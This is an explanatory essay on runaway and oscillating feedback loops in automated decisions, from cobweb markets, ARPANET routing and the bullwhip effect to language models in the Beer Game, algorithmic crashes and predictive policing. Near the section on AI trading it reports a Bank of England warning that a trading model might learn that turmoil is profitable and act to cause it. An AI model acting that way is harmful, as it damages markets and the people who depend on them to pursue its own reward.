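Real estimates of the gain can fall close to the dividing line of −1. Poitras recounts that Henry Moore's 1925 figures for American potatoes had a supply slope of 0.801 and a demand slope of 0.702, which makes the gain −1.14. Moore thought they described a market that returns to equilibrium, but Umberto Ricci showed that they implied ever-wider swings. Ricci also showed that a slightly different supply curve would produce a steady or shrinking cycle. An estimate this close to −1 is weak evidence of whether the swings would grow, hold steady or shrink.

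### When a rule would repeat the farmers' mistake

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected that farmers in the cobweb model never learn. Whenever they expect a price above the stable one, they get a price below it. Anyone who noticed this could profit by speculating, running a farm or selling forecasts, and the profits would last until the pattern disappeared. Muth proposed that firms' expectations are instead "rational", meaning that on average they match what a correct model of the market would predict from the same information.

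If $c = 3$ and farmers expect a price of $P^e$, the actual price is $40 - 1.5P^e$. Only a forecast of 16 comes true. Suppose a disease kills 8 pigs, which pushes the price up to 20. Farmers with rational expectations still plan for 16, and the price returns to 16 the next season. If farmers instead expect the latest price to continue, the price over the next three seasons is 10, 25 and 2.5.

Some evidence supported Muth. In several studies, firms' forecasts moved in the same direction as actual prices, whereas the cobweb model normally implies the opposite. Pig price cycles were also longer than the model predicts. It puts a price peak every two production periods, but Muth noted that peaks for a number of commodities tended to be more than three periods apart. Independent random shocks alone produce a peak every three periods on average, and storage lengthens the gap, so fairly regular rises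 and falls in price don't prove overcorrection.

Muth was less clear about how people come to have rational expectations. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979), DeCanio complained that the literature was "strangely vague" about the mechanism, and argued that whether competition eliminates poor forecasters depends on how costly and difficult good forecasting is.

Farmers may not need to know either curve to reach the rational forecast, though, if they adjust cautiously. In a model that Marc Nerlove proposed in 1958, farmers move their forecast by a fraction $\eta$ of their latest error, which makes the loop gain $1 - \eta(1 + c/2)$. With $c = 3$, the cycle dies out if $\eta$ is below 0.8, and a value of 0.4 takes the forecast to the rational value of 16 in one step.

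An automated rule will repeat the mistake if it treats the latest outcome as a forecast, ignores its own influence, and runs where nobody can profit from its errors or override it. Hospitals can produce this alternation when they refit a risk model to patients they treated because of the previous model's predictions. The problem is worse when many users run the same software. Muth argued that firms' errors hardly affect a market as long as they aren't strongly correlated, but copies of the same program make the same error at the same time.

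Developers could avoid the mistake by estimating the loop gain from successive forecasts, as in Hardt's method, and allowing for it in the next forecast.

### Correcting an error that is already old

Let $x_t$ be the error at step $t$, and suppose that a controller subtracts $k$ times the error from $d$ steps earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

Nerlove's farmers are a case with $d = 0$ and $k = \eta(1 + c/2)$. In general, the error dies out only if

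$$0 < k < 2\cos\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right)$$

At the upper limit, the error oscillates with constant amplitude, advancing by an angle $\omega$ at each step. Substituting $x_t = z^t$, where $z = e^{i\omega}$, gives $z^d(z - 1) = -k$. The two sides have equal magnitude when $k = 2\sin(\omega/2)$. As $k$ rises from zero, they first point in the same direction when $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$. Substituting this $\omega$ into the formula for $k$ gives the limit above, and the oscillation repeats every $2\pi/\omega = 4d + 2$ steps.

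| Delay $d$ | Upper limit on $k$ | Cycle length at the limit | Largest $k$ with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps | 0.035 |

Suppose that $d = 1$ and $k = 1$, and that the error is 8 now and was also 8 one step ago. The controller subtracts the old 8 from the current 8, which brings the error to 0. At the next step it still reads 8 because of the delay, so it subtracts 8 again and the error becomes −8. The errors run 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and repeat this cycle forever. With up-to-date readings, the same controller would have removed the error in one step and stopped. If $k$ is 0.5, the delayed controller's errors run 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0.5 and shrink toward 0.

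Companies that reorder stock before earlier orders arrive make this mistake, and lenders can make it too. Suppose a lender adjusts its default forecasts every month but takes a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. With $d = 12$, the limit on $k$ is about 0.13, so the lender can safely correct only about an eighth of the observed error each month. It could instead adjust once every 13 months and correct the whole error, because each reading would then reflect the previous adjustment. Retraining more often doesn't help unless outcomes also arrive sooner.

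The cycle lengths also weaken one of Muth's objections. One extra step of delay lengthens the cycle at the stability limit from two steps to six, so long pig cycles are evidence against the simplest cobweb model but not against overcorrection in general.

### Delay-based routing on ARPANET

ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, had a routing system that overcorrected. From 1979, each switching computer averaged the delay on each of its outgoing links over ten seconds and broadcast any significant changes. Every computer then sent its packets along the path with the lowest total delay.

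*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) illustrates the problem with two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. If most of the traffic is on A, packets queue there and A's measured delay rises. All the computers receive this measurement and recalculate their routes at the same time, so most or all of the traffic moves to B. The next measurements show a long delay on B and a short one on A, so the traffic moves back. At any moment, half of the capacity between the regions is idle.

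The system worked well in light traffic, when delay came mainly from the time needed to transmit packets and carry them along the line, which doesn't depend on traffic. As traffic grew, queues caused more of the delay, and the measurements became worse at predicting the delay packets would meet after rerouting. The loop gain rose with the load. In Khanna and Zinky's model of a heavily loaded link, the system could settle if it started near equilibrium, but a small disturbance could send it into full swings between overload and idleness.

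Khanna and Zinky blamed three features of the design. A busy link could appear up to 20 times less attractive than a quiet one of the same speed, nothing limited how much a link's reported routing metric could change between updates, and all the computers responded at the same time. The computers could not easily stagger their responses, because each packet carried only its destination and they needed consistent routes to forward it.

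So they changed the link costs instead. The revised metric, adopted in July 1987, averaged each new estimate of a link's use with earlier ones. It limited each change in cost to a little more than half a hop (one hop is the cost of crossing one idle link) and kept a busy link's cost within two hops of an idle link's. A link that had just come into service started at its highest cost so that it would attract traffic gradually.

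These limits greatly reduced the gain. If ordinary shortest-path routing would fill 75% of a link, the old metric assigned the link a cost of four hops, which in their model drove away more than 90% of its traffic. The new metric assigned a cost of two hops, which drove away less than 30%. The new system could still oscillate, but the limits on cost kept the swings small and averaging made them slower.

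Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours in May and August 1987:

| | May | August |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest available path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by about 46% even though traffic rose by 13%, and far fewer packets were lost to congestion. There was no control network, and some of the improvement came from a change in who was communicating with whom, which made the shortest paths 18% shorter. But delay per hop also fell by about 29%, which shorter paths alone don't explain. Khanna and Zinky credit most of the improvement to better load sharing and more stable routes, and the size and timing of the change make that plausible.

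### Navigation apps

Traffic can swing between two roads in the same way if drivers follow an app, and the swing grows with the share of drivers who follow it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads, and an app sends its users to whichever was quicker at the last reading. The other drivers split evenly. If 10% use the app, the roads carry 550 and 450 cars, and the busier road changes at each reading. If 80% use it, the roads carry 900 and 100. An app that divided its users between the roads would avoid the swing.

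Hani Mahmassani warned in 1991, long before mapping apps existed, against assuming that better information would automatically improve traffic, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). Most early studies found large benefits for informed drivers when few others had the information, but more doubtful effects as the share of informed drivers grew.

*Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, a 2026 theoretical paper by Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, starts from studies in which real-time guidance caused congestion or oscillating traffic. It identifies a class of messages about traffic density that guarantees a single stable equilibrium and keeps traffic flowing freely. This resembles the ARPANET solution because it changes the information drivers receive rather than how they choose routes.

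Simulations suggest that rerouting helps most in heavy traffic, the same condition that made it unstable on ARPANET. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) simulates a bypass that is 6% longer than the direct road. In light traffic, using the bypass has no effect distinguishable from noise. In heavy traffic, queues raise the direct road's travel time from 161 to 339 seconds, and diverting most of one stream of vehicles helps the whole fleet. But a vehicle that has received data on only the first part of the direct road may briefly calculate that the congested route is faster.

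Rerouting vehicles more often doesn't necessarily reduce congestion more. *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tests a system that forecasts traffic instead of reacting only to current conditions. In simulation, the system reduced congestion with many fewer route changes than a method that relies on messages between vehicles and roads. A good forecast can shorten the effective delay in a feedback loop, but it has to account for the other vehicles that will act on it.

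Some of the best-known harm from navigation apps comes from sending too many cars down a few roads. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, in 2017. This crowding is a failure of coordination, but it is oscillation only if the traffic keeps switching between routes.

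The best field evidence shows modest benefits from coordinated routing. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. Google chose roughly 100 often-congested road segments in each city. On some days its Maps app steered drivers towards alternatives with similar travel times, and on others it used its normal routing. The change affected under 2% of trips. The median increase in speed was about 2% on the targeted segments and 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic.

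So an app can reroute a small share of drivers without just moving the congestion elsewhere. However, the experiment compared two versions of Google's routing, not roads with and without navigation apps, and results averaged over days could miss swings that last a few minutes. Google also chose the segments based on past congestion, so the extra steering did not respond to the latest readings as ARPANET's routing did. Theory gives good reason to expect navigation apps to cause oscillation, but there is little evidence that this is common on real roads.

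### Several learners predicting one outcome

The apps and the ARPANET computers moved traffic together because they all responded to the same measurements. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a more general version, in which several learners predict an outcome that they all influence. Its example is a group of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts.

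In Piliouras and Yu's model, each learner $i$ has an influence $\lambda_i$, such as a fund's capital, and the total influence is $L = \sum_i \lambda_i$. Raising the predictions lowers the outcome, so the loop is balancing. If every learner fully refitted its model each round and no limit on the models interfered, the loop gain would be $-L$, and the swings would grow once $L$ passed 1. The learners instead take small steps. Each gives its features weights that add up to 1, shifts weight towards features that would reduce its latest error, and rescales the weights. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the weights move.

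They proved two results. For a given set of influences, learning converges to the stable point if the steps are small enough (under some technical conditions). But for any fixed step size, a large enough $L$ makes the system chaotic. This second proof covers learners that have two features, start with the same model and use the same step size. They then move in unison, and a single number $p$, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

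$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{u(p_t - v)}}$$

Here $v$ is the stable weight, and $u$ is proportional to $\eta(1+L)$. Near the stable point, the loop gain is $1 - u\,v(1-v)$. This has the same form as the controller with no delay, with $k = u\,v(1-v)$, so the limit on $k$ is again 2. In Piliouras and Yu's numerical example, $v = 0.7$ and $u = 20\eta(1+L)$, so the gain is $1 - 4.2\eta(1+L)$. They simulated three of the cases below, and the $L = 10$ case comes from applying their formula.

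| Total influence $L$ | Step size $\eta$ | Gain near the stable point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.001 | 0.94 | settles slowly at 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | settles at 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −1.31 | alternates between about 0.50 and 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.05 | −2.15 | chaotic |

In the chaotic case, starting at $p = 0.2$, the weights are 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, and they continue without settling into a visible pattern, although the formula has no randomness. Chaos here means that uncountably many starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate again. The theorem doesn't show that most starting points behave this way, but the simulated path stayed irregular for all 100 rounds, even when the learners estimated their errors from small, noisy samples.

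Adding learners can push a stable system over the limit. If each has an influence of 1 and a step size of 0.05, eight learners settle but nine don't. Halving the step size raises the number that can settle to 18. This is why Piliouras and Yu say that chaos is inevitable once there are enough learners, however cautious they are. But that assumes each new learner adds influence. If the funds divide a fixed amount of capital, $L$ stays the same no matter how many there are.

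The proof also depends on the learners moving in unison. Funds that used different data or updated at different times might partly cancel out one another's corrections. The chaos theorem doesn't cover such funds, so it is better evidence about many copies of one algorithm than about a varied market. The theorem applies equally to a single learner with enough influence, since when learners move together, only their total influence matters.

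## Amplification when automated decisions feed one another

The learners in Piliouras and Yu's model all predicted the same outcome. Decisions can also feed one another in sequence, when the output of one becomes the data for the next. A wholesaler forecasts demand from retailers' orders, and a bookseller's software sets a price based on a rival's. Each decision may be reasonable given its data, but if each one slightly exaggerates its input, the exaggerations multiply.

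Each link multiplies a deviation by its own gain. In a chain, a deviation passes through each link only once, so four links with a gain of 1.3 make it 2.9 times as large, and then it stops growing. If the last link feeds the first, the chain becomes a ring, and the deviation almost triples on every trip around it. The product of the gains is called the loop gain. A ring can run away even if some of its links shrink deviations, as long as the loop gain is above 1.

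### How order swings grow up a supply chain

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shoppers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. They named this the bullwhip effect. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues show that a retailer using a sensible forecasting method is enough to cause it.

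Suppose that deliveries take $L$ weeks and that the retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging the last $p$ weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on the way, up to $L$ weeks of forecast demand. The order therefore replaces what customers just bought and also adjusts the stock target to the new forecast. If the newest week's demand is one unit higher than that of the week dropping out of the average, the forecast rises by $1/p$ and the target by $L/p$. So

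$$\text{order} = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right)\text{newest demand} - \frac{L}{p}\,\text{demand } p \text{ weeks earlier}$$

If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{\text{variance of orders}}{\text{variance of demand}} = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

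If the retailer also keeps safety stock that depends on its recent forecast errors, this expression is a lower bound. With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, it equals 2.12.

Suppose customers buy 10 extra units in one week, and three stages with these settings each forecast from the orders they receive. The table shows each stage's orders relative to normal, starting with its first response.

| Stage | First response | 5 weeks later | 10 weeks later | 15 weeks later |
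|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +14 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | +19.6 | −11.2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Distributor | +27.4 | −23.5 | +6.7 | −0.6 |

Every row adds up to the 10 units that customers bought. But the factory that supplies the distributor has a surge nearly three times that size, followed by a slump almost as large.

Chen and colleagues' lower bound for three separate stages is the product of the single-stage figures, $2.12^3$, or about 9.5. The true figure in this example is higher, about 13.5, because a stage's orders are correlated over time even when customers' purchases are not.

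If all three stages forecast from customer demand, their lead times add up instead of their variance ratios multiplying. With $L = 6$, the formula gives a variance ratio of about 6.3. The distributor would then respond to the 10 extra units by ordering 22 more than usual and later 12 fewer. Sharing information doesn't eliminate the effect, because each stage still has to adjust its own stock target when the forecast changes.

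Averaging over more weeks also reduces amplification. With $p = 20$, the ratio for one stage falls to 1.22, but the retailer takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand. A retailer that never changed its target would order exactly what customers bought, but Chen and colleagues don't recommend this because a forecast contains useful information. They also list causes of amplification unrelated to forecasting: firms order in batches, inflate their orders when they expect a shortage, and stock up during price promotions.

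The variance ratio for one stage can mislead a firm about a long chain. *Some Properties of Decentralized Supply Chains* (Ouyang and Daganzo, 2005) instead breaks orders into cycles of different lengths and measures the most that a stage can magnify any of them. In a chain of identical stages, the maximum for the whole chain is exactly the product of the maximums for each stage. With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, a stage magnifies a ten-week cycle by a factor of 1.8, so three stages magnify it by $1.8^3 \approx 5.8$.

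Suppose a different policy halves a fast cycle at each stage but multiplies a slow one by 1.2, and the fast cycle starts out twice as large. The variance of orders falls by more than half over the first two stages, then rises, and by the fifth stage it exceeds the variance of customer demand. Ouyang and Daganzo simulated a chain that behaves this way. A firm near the customers that checked only its own orders would conclude that the policy was safe.

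### The Beer Game

Unlike Chen and colleagues' retailer, people often don't keep track of the goods they have already ordered. In the Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise from MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy 4 cases of beer a week at first and 8 a week from week 5, but only the retailer sees this, and the players may not talk to one another. Each week, players pay $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive.

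Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with the same information. Customer demand changed only once, but orders and stocks swung in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. (Sterman discarded 37 other games, mainly because of bookkeeping errors, so the sample may favour careful players.)

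Sterman then fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{goods on order})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and $\beta$ is the share of the goods on order that the player counts. Setting both to 1 gave the best results in simulation. The players' average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had ordered. Sterman compares this to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because no food has arrived yet. This is the delayed overcorrection described in the previous section, repeated at four stages. Most players blamed the swings on outside events.

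Croson and Donohue (2006) found in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory* that the bullwhip effect persisted even after they removed its usual operational causes and told every player how customer demand was distributed.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Language models can now play all four roles. In 2026 experiments with the same demand pattern, their average costs were far below those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Without special preparation, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, by 77%. With spending limits and selected information from a central coordinator, the savings reached 50% to 80%. However, the students were not supply-chain professionals, and the game is famous enough that it may have been in the models' training data.

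The averages also hide large differences between runs. The researchers ran each team 30 times with identical prompts and identical demand:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

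In the ordinary bullwhip effect, orders vary more from week to week at each stage up the chain. Here, orders for the same week also varied more from run to run at each stage up the chain, and this variation grew as the game went on. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip". It occurred even when customers bought 4 cases every week, so the variation must have come from the models' own decisions. A slightly different early order changes stocks and backlogs, which change later orders, and the stages above amplify the difference.

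Asking a model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that the problem is a poor ordering policy rather than random noise in single answers. The models overreacted to backlogs and neglected goods already on order, much as Sterman's players did.

A limit on total spending worked better, cutting Qwen's average cost by 22%, its highest cost by 45%, and its relative variation from 26% to 12%. But the researchers set the limit at twice total customer demand, which a real firm would have to estimate.

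Training gave the largest gains when all four stages shared one model that learned from the experience of all four. When each stage trained a separate model on its own costs, the team did worse than with no training. In the best shared training, each agent's score still depended on its own later costs, so the benefit apparently came from shared learning rather than a shared goal.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also reports amplification among language models. In its version of the game, weekly demand is a random number from 0 to 8, and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek play 32 games in each configuration. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% in teams with similar reasoning ability at every stage. Sharing information about stocks and backlogs reduced the variance in all four kinds of team.

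A typical team of models was about as volatile as a typical group of people. Without shared information, the median order variance was 18.7 for one DeepSeek team and 20.5 for a group of human players in an earlier experiment. Jiang and colleagues call the models much steadier than people, but a few extreme human results account for most of the gap between the means, which were 39 for the models and 8,434 for the people.

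They also tried a simple rule that tracks recent demand, and it showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because a test can miss a real effect and the rule caps the size of orders. The finding suggests that a firm should compare a language model with a plain formula, as well as with students, before trusting it to order stock.

### When smoother orders cost more

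A supplier that faces large swings in orders must keep idle capacity, carry extra stock or run short. Ouyang and Daganzo cite estimates that the bullwhip effect raises operating costs by 12.5% to 25%. But the ordering policy that produces the smallest swings isn't always the cheapest.

*Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004) compares two ways for several retailers to order from one factory. Under a rota, the retailers take turns ordering, so the factory receives fairly steady orders. Under batch ordering, each retailer orders in fixed batches whenever its stock runs low. In 160 numerical examples, batch ordering always produced at least as much order variance as the rota, and in one case more than 25 times as much. Yet batch ordering was cheaper in 45% of the examples, and the rota's average cost advantage was only about 1%.

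Batch ordering tended to do better when shipments had high fixed costs, because retailers on a rota then waited a long time for their turn. It also tended to do better when shortages were expensive, because retailers then kept enough stock to withstand delays at the factory. However, Chen and Samroengraja assumed that a single planner chose every setting to minimise total cost. Their result is a good reason not to treat low order variance as a goal in itself, but it does not justify the swings in the Beer Game players' orders, which brought them no benefit.

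The effect is also less common in practice than the theory might suggest. In a 2007 study of American industry data, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt found that wholesalers generally amplified swings in demand, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tended to smooth the swings.

### Two booksellers in a ring

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen explains how the prices got so high in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

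Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop gain was

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 = 1.2684$$

so both prices rose by about 27% a day. From Eisen's first sighting, the two sellers' prices in millions of dollars ran 1.73, 2.20, 2.19, 2.79, 2.78 and 3.54, with profnath's first in each pair. Ten rounds after that sighting, bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's software followed with $134.97. At 27% a day, it takes only about 51 days to get from $134.97 to the peak.

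Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book. It had a better record with customers, so it could list a copy at a higher price and buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it.

A lower markup wouldn't have fixed the ring, because each rule depended only on the other seller's price. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero. If profnath had instead charged $20 plus half of bordeebook's price, the loop gain would have been 0.64, and the prices would have settled at about $55 and $70. The $20 corresponds to the stable signal in Hardt's analysis of retraining. A cap would also have stopped the rise, but the prices would have stayed at the cap.

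Eisen doubted that this was the only such spiral. This one did little harm because buyers could ignore the two listings and get a used copy, but a runaway price does more damage when people have to trade at that price.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average of American share prices fell by 22.6%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a computerised strategy that moves money out of shares as prices fall and back in as they rise. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, notes that these investors mostly traded stock index futures, contracts on the future value of a basket of shares, because futures were cheaper to trade than the shares.

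In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. It puts three times the difference, $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund has $94 million, of which $54 million is in shares. Three times the new difference is $42 million, so it sells $12 million of shares.

This protects one small fund, but large sales push prices down and trigger more sales. Suppose each 1% fall makes insured funds sell enough to push prices down by another $g$%. An initial fall of 4% then grows to $4/(1-g)$%, which is 8% if $g = 0.5$, 20% if $g = 0.8$ and 40% if $g = 0.9$. Nobody knew the value of $g$. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

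Carlson and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate, describe the following sequence:

1. On Wednesday 14 October, news of a large trade deficit raised interest rates, and a tax proposal made corporate takeovers less attractive. Share prices fell.
2. By Friday's close, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost more than 9% in a week. The insurers' models called for more sales than they had yet made. Other investors guessed this and sold first.
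3. On Monday morning, so many sell orders arrived that 95 of the S&P 500 stocks still hadn't opened by 10:00. The published index used their old prices, so it looked too high next to the futures.
4. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the two markets, sold shares in order to buy the cheaper futures. When the shares opened far lower than expected, these traders rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and prices briefly rebounded.
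5. The lower share prices prompted the insurers' models to sell again, this time in both markets. Three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Futures on the S&P 500 ended the day down 29%.

The Task Force blamed both the "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by insurers and a few mutual funds and the traders who sold in anticipation of it. It also blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had assumed it could sell easily, which was true only if the others weren't selling too.

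Other accounts give the loop less weight. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry attributes gaps between futures and share prices to trading delays, late reports and some market makers' efforts to smooth price changes. Carlson adds that demands for extra collateral drained traders' cash, and that overloaded systems left investors unsure whether their orders had gone through. Stock markets abroad also fell steeply, although portfolio insurance was used mainly in the United States.

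The evidence suggests that a reinforcing loop deepened the fall in America, but not that it caused the whole crash. The first losses had outside causes, and people can also sell out of fear when prices fall. Portfolio insurance made such selling automatic, large and easy for other traders to predict.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, automated decisions could feed back into one another within seconds. That September, staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly reported on a market crash that had lasted minutes.

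At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to a target of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

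This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands $m$ times within the next minute, the loop gain of its selling rate would be $0.09m$, which exceeds 1 once $m$ reaches 12. A volume target normally keeps a large order from swamping a quiet market, but here the volume came partly from traders passing the same contracts around.

E-mini prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms had switched off their automated trading in individual shares because the prices looked wrong. With few genuine offers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

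The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being filled, and that more than half of them were filled as prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that they worsened the crash without starting it. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them). Prosecutors said his orders had added to the selling pressure on the day of the crash.

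These accounts can all be partly right. When a feedback loop is close to runaway, a small disturbance can have a very large effect, so it may be more useful to ask what made the gain so high than which order caused the crash.

### Circuit breakers and AI trading

After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force called for circuit breakers, such as price limits and trading halts coordinated across markets. Traders generally thought its proposals too radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988), but American exchanges adopted market-wide halts later that year. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again when it falls 13%, though neither halt applies late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. These rules halted trading four times in March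 2020.

A trading halt gives slower participants time to check the news, find money and place orders to buy, though it doesn't change what the selling programs will do at a given price. Delay destabilised the systems in the previous section because it made corrections late. In a fast crash, the sellers act faster than the buyers who could correct the price, so pausing all trading can let those buyers catch up.

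But people may sell sooner if they expect a halt. Early in the afternoon of 19 October 1987, news broke that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible temporary halt. Carlson reports that this prompted further sales by traders who feared being locked into their positions. A halt may have helped the next day, when share prices began to rebound as the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in futures and options, then fell again when the futures market reopened. Neither episode isolates the effect of a halt, because companies were also announcing plans to buy back their shares and the Federal Reserve had promised to supply cash.

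A trading halt also helps only if the crash reaches its threshold. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, which didn't trigger the market-wide halt because the rule required a 10% fall. The five-second pause came from a separate safeguard in the futures market. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with price bands that move with recent trading.

AI trading could recreate the conditions of the 1987 crash if many firms rely on similar models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such firms could take similar positions and react the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

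## Decisions that choose their own evidence

Traders in a falling market can see the price, but many other decision-makers observe outcomes only in the cases they act on. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, and a police force finds more crime in the streets its officers visit. So a lender's records show the mistake of approving someone who defaults, but not the mistake of refusing someone who would have repaid.

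Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants whose predicted default rate is below 10%. Two groups both have a true rate of 8%, but small early samples lead the lender to predict 5% for the first and 12% for the second. It lends to the first group, observes 8% and corrects its estimate. It never lends to the second, so that estimate stays at 12% however often the lender retrains its model.

A feedback loop can distort records that began as a fair sample. This is a different problem from data that were biased from the start, which can mislead even a model that has no influence on later records, though the two often occur together. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that if police find additional crime wherever an algorithm sends them, even representative data will become unrepresentative. Cleaning the historical data removes the initial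 bias but does not stop the loop from distorting later records.

### An urn model of police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the loop with one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The model favours the police by assuming that officers discover crime at its true rate and never make a false record.

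If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to A settles at an arbitrary value. With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls at the start, the long-run share is a random draw from the beta distribution with parameters $n_A$ and $n_B$. One ball of each colour makes every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. With those numbers of balls at the start, the share would almost always end within about three points of its starting value, 61.6%. The loop gain here is 1. An area that gets 62% of the patrols produces 62% of the new records on average, so the data provide no evidence against the starting split.

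Now suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of discovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. B's share of the new records is then always slightly larger than its share of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of the patrols is certain to approach 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

That result says nothing about speed. On average, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's:

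$$\frac{n_B(t)}{n_B(0)} = \left(\frac{n_A(t)}{n_A(0)}\right)^{1.1}$$

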